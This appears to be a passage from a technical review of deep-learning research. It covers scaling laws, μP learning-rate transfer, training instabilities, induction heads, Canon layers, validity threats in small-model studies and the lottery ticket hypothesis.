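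Mayilvahanan and others found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding, which means researchers can compare two architectures by their losses. But researchers can't use it to predict what a model with a loss of 1.9 will be able to do, or to compare datasets.

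### Nobody can derive the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain them. Simon and colleagues report that six years later no theory can reliably predict the exponents of realistic models from the data and the architecture.

Several theories could explain the exponents. One treats examples as points in a space with d dimensions, where halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many examples. Data with many dimensions would therefore give a small exponent, as observed. Other theories start from how often the things a model has to learn occur in the data, or from interference between features, as in the superposition account from the previous section. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer, which would rule out any explanation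 based on data alone.

The scaling exponent that a theory has to match depends on whether one first subtracts the unavoidable loss E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla results imply an exponent of about 0.15 for compute with E subtracted, and about 0.05 without. E is itself an estimate from the same fit, so an error in E changes the first exponent.

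Theorists have had more success with the best model size. Porian and colleagues cite a derivation by Paquette and others, who found that it scales as exactly C^0.50 for linear regression on random features, the kind of model used to explain double descent. Paquette and others conjecture that this is part of a universal pattern. But Porian and colleagues also cite a study that found an exponent of 0.35 for plain networks without attention, so the pattern can't cover every architecture.

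### From a narrow network to a wide one

A company can use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train, but it also has to choose a learning rate. Training the model once costs millions of dollars, so the company can't try twenty rates on it. In an ordinary setup, the best rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small proxy model is too high for the large one.

A rough calculation shows why. A unit in a hidden layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the inputs are all about 1 in size. The initial weights are random and about 1/√n in size, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum is about 1 at any width. An update is different, because training pushes the weights in a coordinated direction and the changes add up. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, which changes the sum by up to nη:

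| Width | Learning rate | Change in the sum after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.256 |

The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the change the same as the width n grows. Going from width 256 to 4,096 means dividing it by 16. The weights that represent the input tokens don't need this reduction, because the network looks up a single row of them for each token and doesn't sum across the width.

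This rule is part of the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and others derived by studying the limit as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that if the initial weights and learning rates are scaled so that the network learns without blowing up, it approaches one of two limits, corresponding to lazy and rich training. μP gives the rich limit, in which the features still change during training however wide the network is. This requires smaller initial weights in the last layer, about 1/n instead of 1/√n, as well as the lower learning rates. If a narrow and a wide network both approximate the same infinitely wide one, they should train well with the same base learning rate.

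Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. They also transferred settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, and again beat the published results. That search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Beating published results doesn't show that the transferred settings were the best ones. Nobody ran the full search at 6.7 billion parameters to check, since the method is meant to avoid that search.

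The theory behind this describes what happens at infinite width, but does little to explain why the best learning rate already stops changing much at a width of a few hundred. Noci and others found that under μP the sharpness of the loss develops in nearly the same way at different widths, which may help explain it. Since sharpness determines the largest stable learning rate, this fits the behaviour at the edge of stability. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for linear networks.

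### Is weight decay doing the work?

The calculation above assumes that the weights are random while the updates are coordinated. This is true at the start of training, but later the weights consist largely of earlier updates, so they are coordinated too. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly in practical setups such as language-model training. They credit weight decay with keeping the updates comparable across widths for the rest of training.

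Another rough calculation makes this plausible. Let w be the length of a layer's list of weights and ηu the length of one update. If the updates are roughly perpendicular to the weights, each step adds η²u² to w², while weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλw². These balance when

ηu/w = √(2ηλ)

so the relative size of an update ends up depending only on the product ηλ. People who use μP usually keep this product fixed, which means that when they cut the learning rate 16-fold, they raise λ 16-fold. The wide network's relative updates are then smaller only at the beginning and later catch up with the narrow network's. This is just what a longer warmup would do, and Kosson and colleagues report that they could largely replace the μP scaling with a modified warmup.

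Their result changes the explanation for the 1/n rule's success, though the rule is still useful. It also explains why the rule had worked poorly with the more common kind of weight decay, where a lower learning rate automatically means less decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which transfer helps mostly early in training, unless one adjusts the weight decay.

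*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, even with ηλ fixed, the best base learning rate drifts downwards as the width grows if larger models also train for longer, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so a network 16 times as wide takes 256 times as many steps, and the total amount of decay grows by the same factor. The paper also reports results with the total held constant, but notes that there is no good theoretical reason to do this.

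Lourie and colleagues suggest that learning-rate transfer works because large models tolerate a wider range of settings, so a rough rule is often good enough. Instead of using μP, some researchers fit a power law to the best learning rates of small models, which also works reasonably well. Successful transfer is therefore only weak evidence for the theory behind it. A stronger test would be to measure the size of the updates inside the network, as Kosson and colleagues did.

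### Making small models fail like large ones

Large training runs sometimes become unstable at settings that worked well for smaller models. These instabilities are expensive to study because each attempt to reproduce one may take another large run. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate.

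One instability involves attention, which uses a softmax to turn a score for each pair of positions into weights. In unstable runs the scores grow until nearly all the weight goes to a single position, and training can then break down. The other instability affects the scores of the possible next tokens. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop them from drifting far from zero together.

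Teams with large models had already found remedies for both problems. They normalize the two lists of numbers that go into each attention score, and they add a small penalty to the loss to counter the drifting scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that both remedies worked just as well in small models at high learning rates. This is much better evidence of a shared cause than a similar-looking spike in the loss would be. The width calculation suggests why a high learning rate can stand in for size. Without the 1/n rule, increasing either the width or the learning rate makes a network change more at each step.

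They also used small models to predict problems in larger ones. They tracked how the largest attention scores grew with model size, extrapolated to a larger model than they had yet trained, and correctly predicted that it would be unstable at a high learning rate. They also noticed that gradients shrink as models grow. Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero, and in large enough models the gradients become as small as this constant. The updates then become too small, and lowering the constant fixes the problem. Engineers can look for both problems in models that still train well, but only because they know which quantities to measure.

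## Induction heads and Canon layers: small transformers on synthetic text

The small models behind scaling laws are trained on ordinary text, and nobody can list everything that predicting it requires. To study what a transformer is doing, researchers therefore often give it synthetic sequences whose correct continuation they know. One line of this work found the induction head, a mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. Another compared architectures on synthetic tasks and arrived at the Canon layer, a small addition to the transformer that directly performs the first half of what an induction head does.

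### How an induction head works

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes three lists of numbers from what the network currently stores there: a query, a key and a value. To score the current position and each earlier one, the head multiplies the current position's query by the key of the position being scored, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The head does not use later positions, because they contain the tokens that the model has to predict.

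Take the sequence K 7 M 2 K. If the pattern repeats, the next token is 7. A transformer can find it with two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, the first head attends to the previous position and copies its token. Position 2 then stores "7, preceded by K".
2. At position 5, the second head uses the current token, K, as its query and compares it with the stored predecessors. Position 2 matches, so the head copies the 7 from there and raises its score as the next token.

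| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | 7 | M | 2 | K |
| Stored predecessor | none | K | 7 | M | 2 |
| Second head's weight at position 5 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The second head is the induction head. The weights in the table assume a score of 5 for the match and 0 for every other position. Among 500 positions, the same scores would give the match only 23% of the weight, so the match needs a much higher score in a long text. This may be one reason induction heads emerge more slowly in longer contexts, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found.

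An attention-only model needs two layers for this. In the first layer, a head computes the key at position 2 from the token 7 alone, so the key contains no information about K. Position 1 holds K, but it can't contain information about the 7 that comes after it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't succeed by remembering which ones usually go together. The definition doesn't specify which circuit produces this behaviour, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2. In that circuit, the first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the second attends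 to the position after it.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much the models benefited from earlier text by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the abrupt rise.

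As one would expect, the models got better at completing later occurrences of "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Induction heads and the improvement may appear together because they have a common cause. The models might learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would also make many other two-step circuits possible. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key was a blend of the current position's key and the previous one's, in proportions set by training. This gives a single layer information that normally requires two. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

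They also switched off individual heads in trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all the benefit from earlier text seemed to come from induction heads. They considered the evidence weaker for small models with MLP layers, where the benefit could also come from interactions between the MLP and attention layers.

They ran no such ablations on their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the evidence is that the heads and the improvement appear at about the same time, in runs with only about 15 saved versions each. They also found heads in the largest model that passed the random-token test and did more than copy. One matched words between English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given labelled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These hand-picked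 examples make it plausible that induction heads do more general work in large models, but they don't show how much.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

In-context learning usually means that a model solves a new problem after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

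Researchers compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, from which the model couldn't infer the task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

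The top 2% of heads by each measure hardly overlapped, but the two scores were correlated, so removing induction heads also removes some heads that serve both functions. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

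On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. The original finding was about using earlier text to predict later text, and it still looks right for that ability in small models, but it was a weak basis for explaining how large models learn from examples.

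*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences only at chance level after their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. The control removed random heads of other kinds, so the experiment doesn't distinguish heads that only do induction from heads that also do another job.

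Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads also help a model learn function vector heads, which are more complex. In the seven models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Ablating a finished model can't reveal whether one kind of head helps the model learn the other, but researchers could test this by removing induction heads during training.

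Biderman and colleagues complain that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often only one saved version. The work on induction heads is an exception, and comparing models of different sizes exposed the limits of the first explanation.

### Five tasks for comparing architectures

Academic researchers usually compare architectures by training models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and running benchmarks. Allen-Zhu (2025) argued in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, that this method can't rank architectures reliably. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on standard benchmarks and by 9 on one retrieval test, so a 2-point gain may be luck. Models of this size also do no better than guessing on questions that take two steps of reasoning, so their scores can't be used to tell which architecture reasons better.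 Comparing losses is also unreliable, because an architecture that memorizes quickly can have a low loss early in training and still reason badly.

Allen-Zhu, then at Meta, designed five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Read links such as A→C, C→B and B→A, then name the item k steps after a given one | Depth of reasoning |
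| Brevo | Read which items depend on which, then list everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Store invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times | Knowledge per parameter |
| Mano | Evaluate nested expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d) modulo 23 | Computing with stored facts |
| Lano | Produce sentences of an invented grammar whose symbols are ambiguous on their own | Hierarchical structure |

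With the links in the table, the item two steps after A is B. The model has to answer without writing down intermediate steps. In the hardest version of Depo, the chain has 16 steps and each item's name is five to seven tokens long.

The training data always includes easier versions of a problem, such as one-step and two-step questions alongside eight-step ones. Allen-Zhu argues that without them, models may learn the hard versions only after a long and unpredictable delay, as in grokking. All architectures get the same amount of training, so an architecture that fails at a skill learns it slowly and might still succeed with more training.

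### A layer that mixes neighbouring tokens

Attention is an expensive way to find out what the previous token was. A Canon layer supplies this information directly. If hₜ is the list of numbers stored at position t, the layer computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and training sets the weights w₀ to w₃. They are the same at every position.

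Suppose the network represents K as (1, 1) and 7 as (2, 2). Let all the weights for the first entry be zero, and for the second let w₀ be −1, w₁ be 1 and the rest zero. At position 2 in the earlier example, the layer turns (2, 2) into (2, 1), which records both the 7 and the K before it. When K appears again, a single attention layer can find this position and copy the 7. Allen-Zhu found that a one-layer transformer with Canon layers could copy 500 tokens at a width of 16. Without them it needed a width of 128, because it had to gather most of the text at one position for the network after the attention layer to match.

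Olsson and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the same idea with their blended keys. Other designs, including Primer and Mamba, had also used short weighted sums over neighbouring tokens, called short convolutions. Allen-Zhu added the initial hₜ, so that the layer starts from the existing value, and used the layer in four places: before attention (A), on the queries, keys and values (B), before the small network that follows attention (C), and inside that network (D). Together, the four add less than half a percent to a small model's parameter count.

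### Gains on the synthetic tasks

On Depo with up to eight steps, an ordinary 12-layer transformer got almost no four-step questions right. With Canon layers, it got more than half of the eight-step questions right. On the hardest version, the ordinary transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu estimates that, overall, Canon layers multiply reasoning depth by two to four, with gains of about 30% on Brevo and Mano and 10–15% in stored knowledge.

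The link with induction heads can't explain most of the gain in reasoning depth. Canon layers save at most one attention layer in finding a match, and one extra layer doesn't double or quadruple that depth. Two other results support this. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered just a small part of the gain. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference on one-step questions but helped a great deal on questions that took two or more steps.

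In Allen-Zhu's explanation, the network learns to answer one-step questions first, then two-step ones, and so on. For each new step, the lower layers have to store details that the previous step didn't require, often at earlier positions in the text. Canon layers give the gradient a short path back to those positions. The experiments rule out the simpler explanation, but the evidence for Allen-Zhu's is less direct. His explanation extends a theory of networks without a time axis, partly by analogy.

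Canon layers also changed how architectures compared. Linear models compress the text into a memory of fixed size, so they need less computation to process long texts. Gated linear attention, one of the simplest, lets old contents fade and adds new ones. It did badly on the synthetic tasks, but with Canon layers it matched or beat Mamba2, a more elaborate linear model with a built-in short convolution. Removing that convolution reduced Mamba2's performance to the level of gated linear attention without Canon layers.

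*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) partly supports this. It added Mamba2's components to linear attention one at a time and found that convolving over just two tokens gave most of the convolution's benefit. But it ranked the convolution second in importance, so Mamba2's other components evidently matter too.

### What happened on real text

At the academic scale, ordinary transformers scored about the same on real text with and without Canon layers. Allen-Zhu's argument about noise predicts this result, but it would also occur if the layers were useless, and only larger runs could show which explanation was right.

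Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, reports 64 of them, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens each. A single 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. These are the average scores on 13 benchmarks after a trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers:

| Architecture | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
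| Gated linear attention | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

For transformers, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version matched the plain version's final score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on about 28% fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate of the plain models as well. In the study by Wen and colleagues, tuning the baseline in this way shrank the gains of many optimizers. The Canon transformers also used a reduced form of the usual position encoding, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

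Several predictions from the synthetic tasks came true. Gated linear attention caught up with Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory already holds instead of just adding to it. At the largest size, though, Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU. Linear models were also worse at recall than transformers. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Transformers got at least 99.5% right, and linear models got between 72% and 98%.

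Other claims held up less well. Part 4.1 had concluded that adding Canon layers to linear models never hurts, but they lowered the smallest Mamba2's MMLU score by about two points. Allen-Zhu had also predicted that Mamba2 would gain least. Its training loss did improve least at every size, but at 3 billion parameters its benchmark average rose more than Gated DeltaNet's. Gated linear attention's gain also shrank, from 2.8 points in the smallest model to 0.4 in the largest.

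The most striking synthetic result, the gain in reasoning depth, remains untested on real text. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage vanished when unrelated text was mixed in. Since the models could not reliably complete even these two steps, the test could not show which architecture can reason through more steps.

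### Tests by other researchers

Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, provide the best independent test, though only of the convolution on queries, keys and values. They also tried a version whose mixing weights depend on the current token, an option that Allen-Zhu had left open because the extra cost might not pay off. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

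| Model | Perplexity on held-out text | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| 305 million parameters, plain | 19.12 | 47.26 |
| With fixed mixing weights | 18.66 | 46.86 |
| With token-dependent weights | 18.01 | 48.90 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, plain | 11.71 | 58.35 |
| With fixed mixing weights | 11.50 | 58.94 |
| With token-dependent weights | 11.24 | 59.70 |

Fixed weights improved the perplexity at both sizes but lowered the benchmark average of the smaller model. The perplexities are better evidence, because benchmark differences of half a point are well within the seed noise that Allen-Zhu measured. Token-dependent weights helped more, and a plain model widened to the same number of parameters still performed worse. From their fitted curves, Sieberling and colleagues estimate that a plain transformer needs 1.33 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

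The idea for this improvement came from a synthetic task in which the model has to look up keys of one, two or three tokens, and a marker at the end gives the key's length. Fixed weights always mix in the same number of tokens, so they can't isolate keys of different lengths. The token-dependent version did better on this task at a given model size, and the advantage carried over to real text.

A much smaller replication gives less support for using Canon layers in all four places. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, part of a software project's documentation, trained models with 4 million parameters on simple stories. Using all four lowered the loss from 1.301 to 1.226, but using Canon layers only on the queries, keys and values lowered it to 1.215. Allen-Zhu had found that the benefits of the different placements add up. The difference between the two versions is small, and the experiment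 used only one learning rate and tiny models, so it doesn't settle whether the fourth placement helps.

Developers also disagree about whether to use short convolutions. According to Allen-Zhu, two open models with more than 500 billion parameters, Inkling and Marin, have since added them. Sieberling and colleagues note that some of the newest linear models, including Mamba-3, have dropped them.

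### What a known answer buys

In both cases, the synthetic sequences let researchers attribute a success to one ability. A model that continues a repeated random sequence must be using the text in front of it, and a model that answers eight-step questions but fails at nine steps has a measurable reasoning depth. The differences between models are also large, sometimes 90% against 5%, whereas on web text they are around two points, with noise of similar size. The experiments also take little compute. One of Allen-Zhu's synthetic runs takes at most 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

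The choice of a synthetic task can favour a particular answer. Depo and Brevo put the two ends of each link next to each other, which suits Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu partly guarded against this by using names so long that a link doesn't fit into the layer's four-token window. The random-token test had a similar limitation. It identified heads that copy, but separate experiments were needed to find out what those heads contribute to other tasks.

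Allen-Zhu's tasks also assume that an architecture that learns a skill faster from plentiful, well-graded examples will learn it faster from web text, where such examples are rare. After the large runs, Allen-Zhu argued that synthetic tasks are better than real pretraining at telling architectures apart. That seems right for detecting a difference. But if we blame the benchmark whenever a gain fails to appear on real text, no result on real text can count as evidence against the synthetic tasks.

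Researchers could test the assumption directly by training two models, one with Canon layers and one without, on pretraining data that includes simple reasoning examples from early on. Allen-Zhu recommends this mixture because such skills are hard for models to learn later. If both models learned to answer two-step questions about ordinary text, researchers could finally compare how much further each one gets.

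## How a minimal setting is justified, and how the justification fails

The dispute over Canon layers is about whether the skills that models learn from artificial sequences are the ones they need for web text. Every minimal setting raises a question of this kind, and the answer depends on what the researchers simplified. They can remove a component, let some quantity such as the width go to infinity, use synthetic data with a known answer, or shrink the whole system. The earlier cases cover all four, often in combination:

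| Phenomenon | What researchers simplified | Quantitative prediction | Result at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | Removed feature learning, which leaves linear regression | Test error peaks when there are as many features as examples | Many image networks show the peak, mostly with wrong labels; large language models generally don't |
| Grokking | Replaced natural data with arithmetic tables | Below a critical amount of data, a network that has grokked stops generalizing, whatever the weight decay | No language model has shown the full delay |
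| Edge of stability | Removed the noise of random batches | Sharpness levels off at 2/η | Common in language models of up to 787 million parameters, with exceptions such as some small-batch runs |
| Superposition | Used artificial features and a single table of weights | In strong superposition, loss is inversely proportional to width | Language models fit this, but their neurons seem to mix fewer unrelated concepts than expected |
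| Best model size | Shrank the model | Size grows as C^0.50 | Chinchilla beat a model four times as large |
| Learning-rate transfer | Took the width to infinity | The best learning rate falls as 1/width | Settings tuned at 40 million parameters worked at 6.7 billion, though weight decay may explain much of this |
| Induction heads | Removed all layers except attention, and used random tokens | A model needs at least two layers | Models of up to 13 billion parameters have such heads, but other heads matter more for learning from examples |
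| Canon layers | Replaced text with five artificial tasks | Models can reason through two to four times as many steps | Slightly better benchmark scores; nobody has tested the extra steps on real text |

### Removing the nonlinearity

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without its nonlinear functions, so its output is just a product of matrices applied to the input:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

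A deep linear network has no nonlinearities, so a single matrix could compute the same function. But training adjusts each of the network's matrices separately, which makes the problem much harder than linear regression. Simon and colleagues list several behaviours of ordinary networks that still occur without the nonlinearities, including the oscillations at the edge of stability.

In 2014 Saxe and others solved the training of these networks exactly. They assumed very small steps, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and initial weights that line up with the task. The task then splits into independent components, each with a strength s (a singular value of the matrix that relates inputs to outputs). In a two-layer network, and with time in suitable units, the amount a that the network has learned of a component follows

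da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, and faster for stronger components. Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at a = 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong one by time 1.04 and half of the weak one by time 3.45. At time 2, it has learned nearly all of the strong component and 5% of the weak one.

With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and the network would learn the same fraction of every component at any time. Depth therefore causes the strict order of learning, even though it adds nothing to what the network can compute. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. The resemblance is loose, because "simple" has no exact meaning for ordinary networks comparable to a large singular value.

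### Choosing the right limit

Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it describes a real litre of gas very well. A similar approach helps with wide networks, because a researcher can describe the units in a layer as a population without following each one.

The difficulty is that a network can have more than one limit, such as the lazy and rich limits at infinite width. Researchers found the lazy limit first and could calculate almost everything about it, but its formulas often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

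Depth still poses the same problem. In a residual network, each layer's contribution has to shrink as the number of layers grows. The signal changes smoothly from layer to layer if the contribution shrinks as 1/depth, but wanders randomly if it shrinks as 1/√depth. Transformers scaled in these two ways learn qualitatively different solutions, and according to Simon and colleagues it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

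### Known answers and smaller copies

Synthetic data lets researchers control what a model has seen. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a transformer with 280 million parameters on 80 million short programs for less than $200. Every program is a true statement, such as one that adds 3 and 4 and checks that the result is 7. On programs that compared two computed numbers, the small model got 100% right and GPT-5 got 95%.

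Webb and Ramapuram then redefined the symbols for GPT-5, so that the character 9, for example, stood for the number 6. The instructions explained every symbol, but GPT-5 no longer gave useful answers within 2,000 output tokens, because what it had learned in training interfered with the test. The small model would presumably fail on the new symbols too, so this result doesn't show that it is better at the task. The small model's advantage is that Webb and Ramapuram know exactly what it trained on. When two equal numbers lay outside its training range, it compared them correctly only 46% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which numbers lie outside GPT-5's training range.

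Of the ways to simplify a system, shrinking it changes the least, because it keeps the same kind of data, architecture and training rule. Results from the smaller system predict the larger one's loss well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It also cites a study in which small models no longer reliably showed which training data was best once other training settings changed.

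### Four ways a finding can be invalid

König and colleagues treat research on large models as a series of questions about cause and effect. How would a change a to a training recipe ψ alter an outcome y? The answer is

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

which is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. In the studies of Muon, a replaces AdamW with Muon, y is the final loss, and ψ is everything else about the run. Hardly anyone can afford to train the largest models twice, so researchers estimate τ in some cheaper way. König and colleagues borrow four tests for such estimates from the social sciences.

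A result is statistically valid if a finite, noisy sample gives a reliable estimate. Small models help because researchers can train many of them, but they also need more runs. Lourie and colleagues could see their scaling law only after an extensive search for good settings. They also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter. This number dropped to about one as their models grew, so poor tuning is a bigger risk in small models.

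Even a reliable estimate lacks internal validity if it reflects a coincidence rather than the proposed cause. Santurkar and colleagues found this problem in the covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization, which attributes faster training to steadier layer inputs. When they made the inputs unsteady again, training stayed fast. Minimal settings usually have good internal validity because the experimenter controls everything, but comparisons of published models have poor internal validity. Newer models reach a given benchmark score with less compute, but their developers changed the architecture and chose training data closer to the benchmarks, so the scores alone can't separate the two causes.

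A finding has external validity if an effect seen with one training recipe also holds for the recipe people care about. The full-batch experiments at the edge of stability, for example, couldn't show what happens with random batches, where Cai and colleagues later found exceptions. König and colleagues consider a lack of external validity the main threat to research with small models. More small runs can't remove that threat, so someone has to train larger models.

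A study has construct validity if its measurements stand for the concepts in its claim. The work on induction heads had a problem with construct validity because researchers used "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

König and colleagues think that small models usually pass this last test, because the change and the outcome are the same as in the large model. That is true of scaling laws, but most settings in the table differ from large models in more than size. A feature in the toy model of superposition is an entry in a list, and nobody has such a list for a real network. Reasoning depth in Allen-Zhu's tasks is the number of links a model can follow. If a prediction from such a setting fails in a large model, the effect may have disappeared with scale, or the researchers may have been measuring something else in the minimal setting.

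### From idea to signature to experiment

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a way to move from the simple setting to the realistic one. Researchers start with an idea, which is a claim about how a system behaves, including where it should apply and where it may fail. The idea has to predict a signature, meaning a measurable pattern in a realistic model. Researchers then design an experiment to test for that pattern. They vary whatever should strengthen or weaken it and include a negative control, which is a case where the idea predicts no effect.

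One of the paper's examples is the idea that very wide networks train lazily. If this idea applies to real networks, their predictions should follow those of their linear approximations early in training, more closely in wider networks, and depart from them as the networks' features change. Lee and others trained image networks alongside their linear approximations and saw this pattern.

A hypothetical example in the same paper is less convincing. The hypothesis is that attention makes a language model stay closer to the topic of a longer prompt. The signature would be that prompt and output become more similar as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens, and the negative control would be a simple recurrent network, which has no attention. But a longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic, and a simple recurrent network may lose the topic just because it writes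 badly. A model like Mamba2 would be a better control, because it also lacks ordinary attention but writes fluently.

Vague signatures make such alternative explanations harder to exclude. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts coarse patterns like "usually increasing" because real models are noisy, but many ideas predict an increase, and very few predict a result as specific as the sharpness settling at 2 divided by the learning rate.

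Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks that reviewers shouldn't ask for larger models once the signature is clearly visible within the stated scope. König and colleagues insist on larger runs, which seems to conflict with this, but both positions are reasonable as long as someone who tested prompts of 200 tokens, for example, makes no claims about longer ones. In practice, ideas often become famous in a more general form than their experiments support.

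### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, which is called pruning. If they train the pruned network from scratch, though, it usually does worse than the full one. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it could do just as well if it started from the right weights. Their procedure was as follows:

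1. Give the network random initial weights and train it.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is small enough.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognized handwritten digits, the pruned version reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights left, test accuracy was about 0.3 points higher than the full network's. Frankle and Carbin also kept the surviving connections but gave them new random weights. At 21%, these networks took 2.5 times as long to reach their lowest validation loss as pruned networks that kept their original starting weights, and they were half a point less accurate. The choice of connections alone therefore couldn't explain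 the result.

They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets, and hypothesized that every randomly initialized network contains one. They also conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

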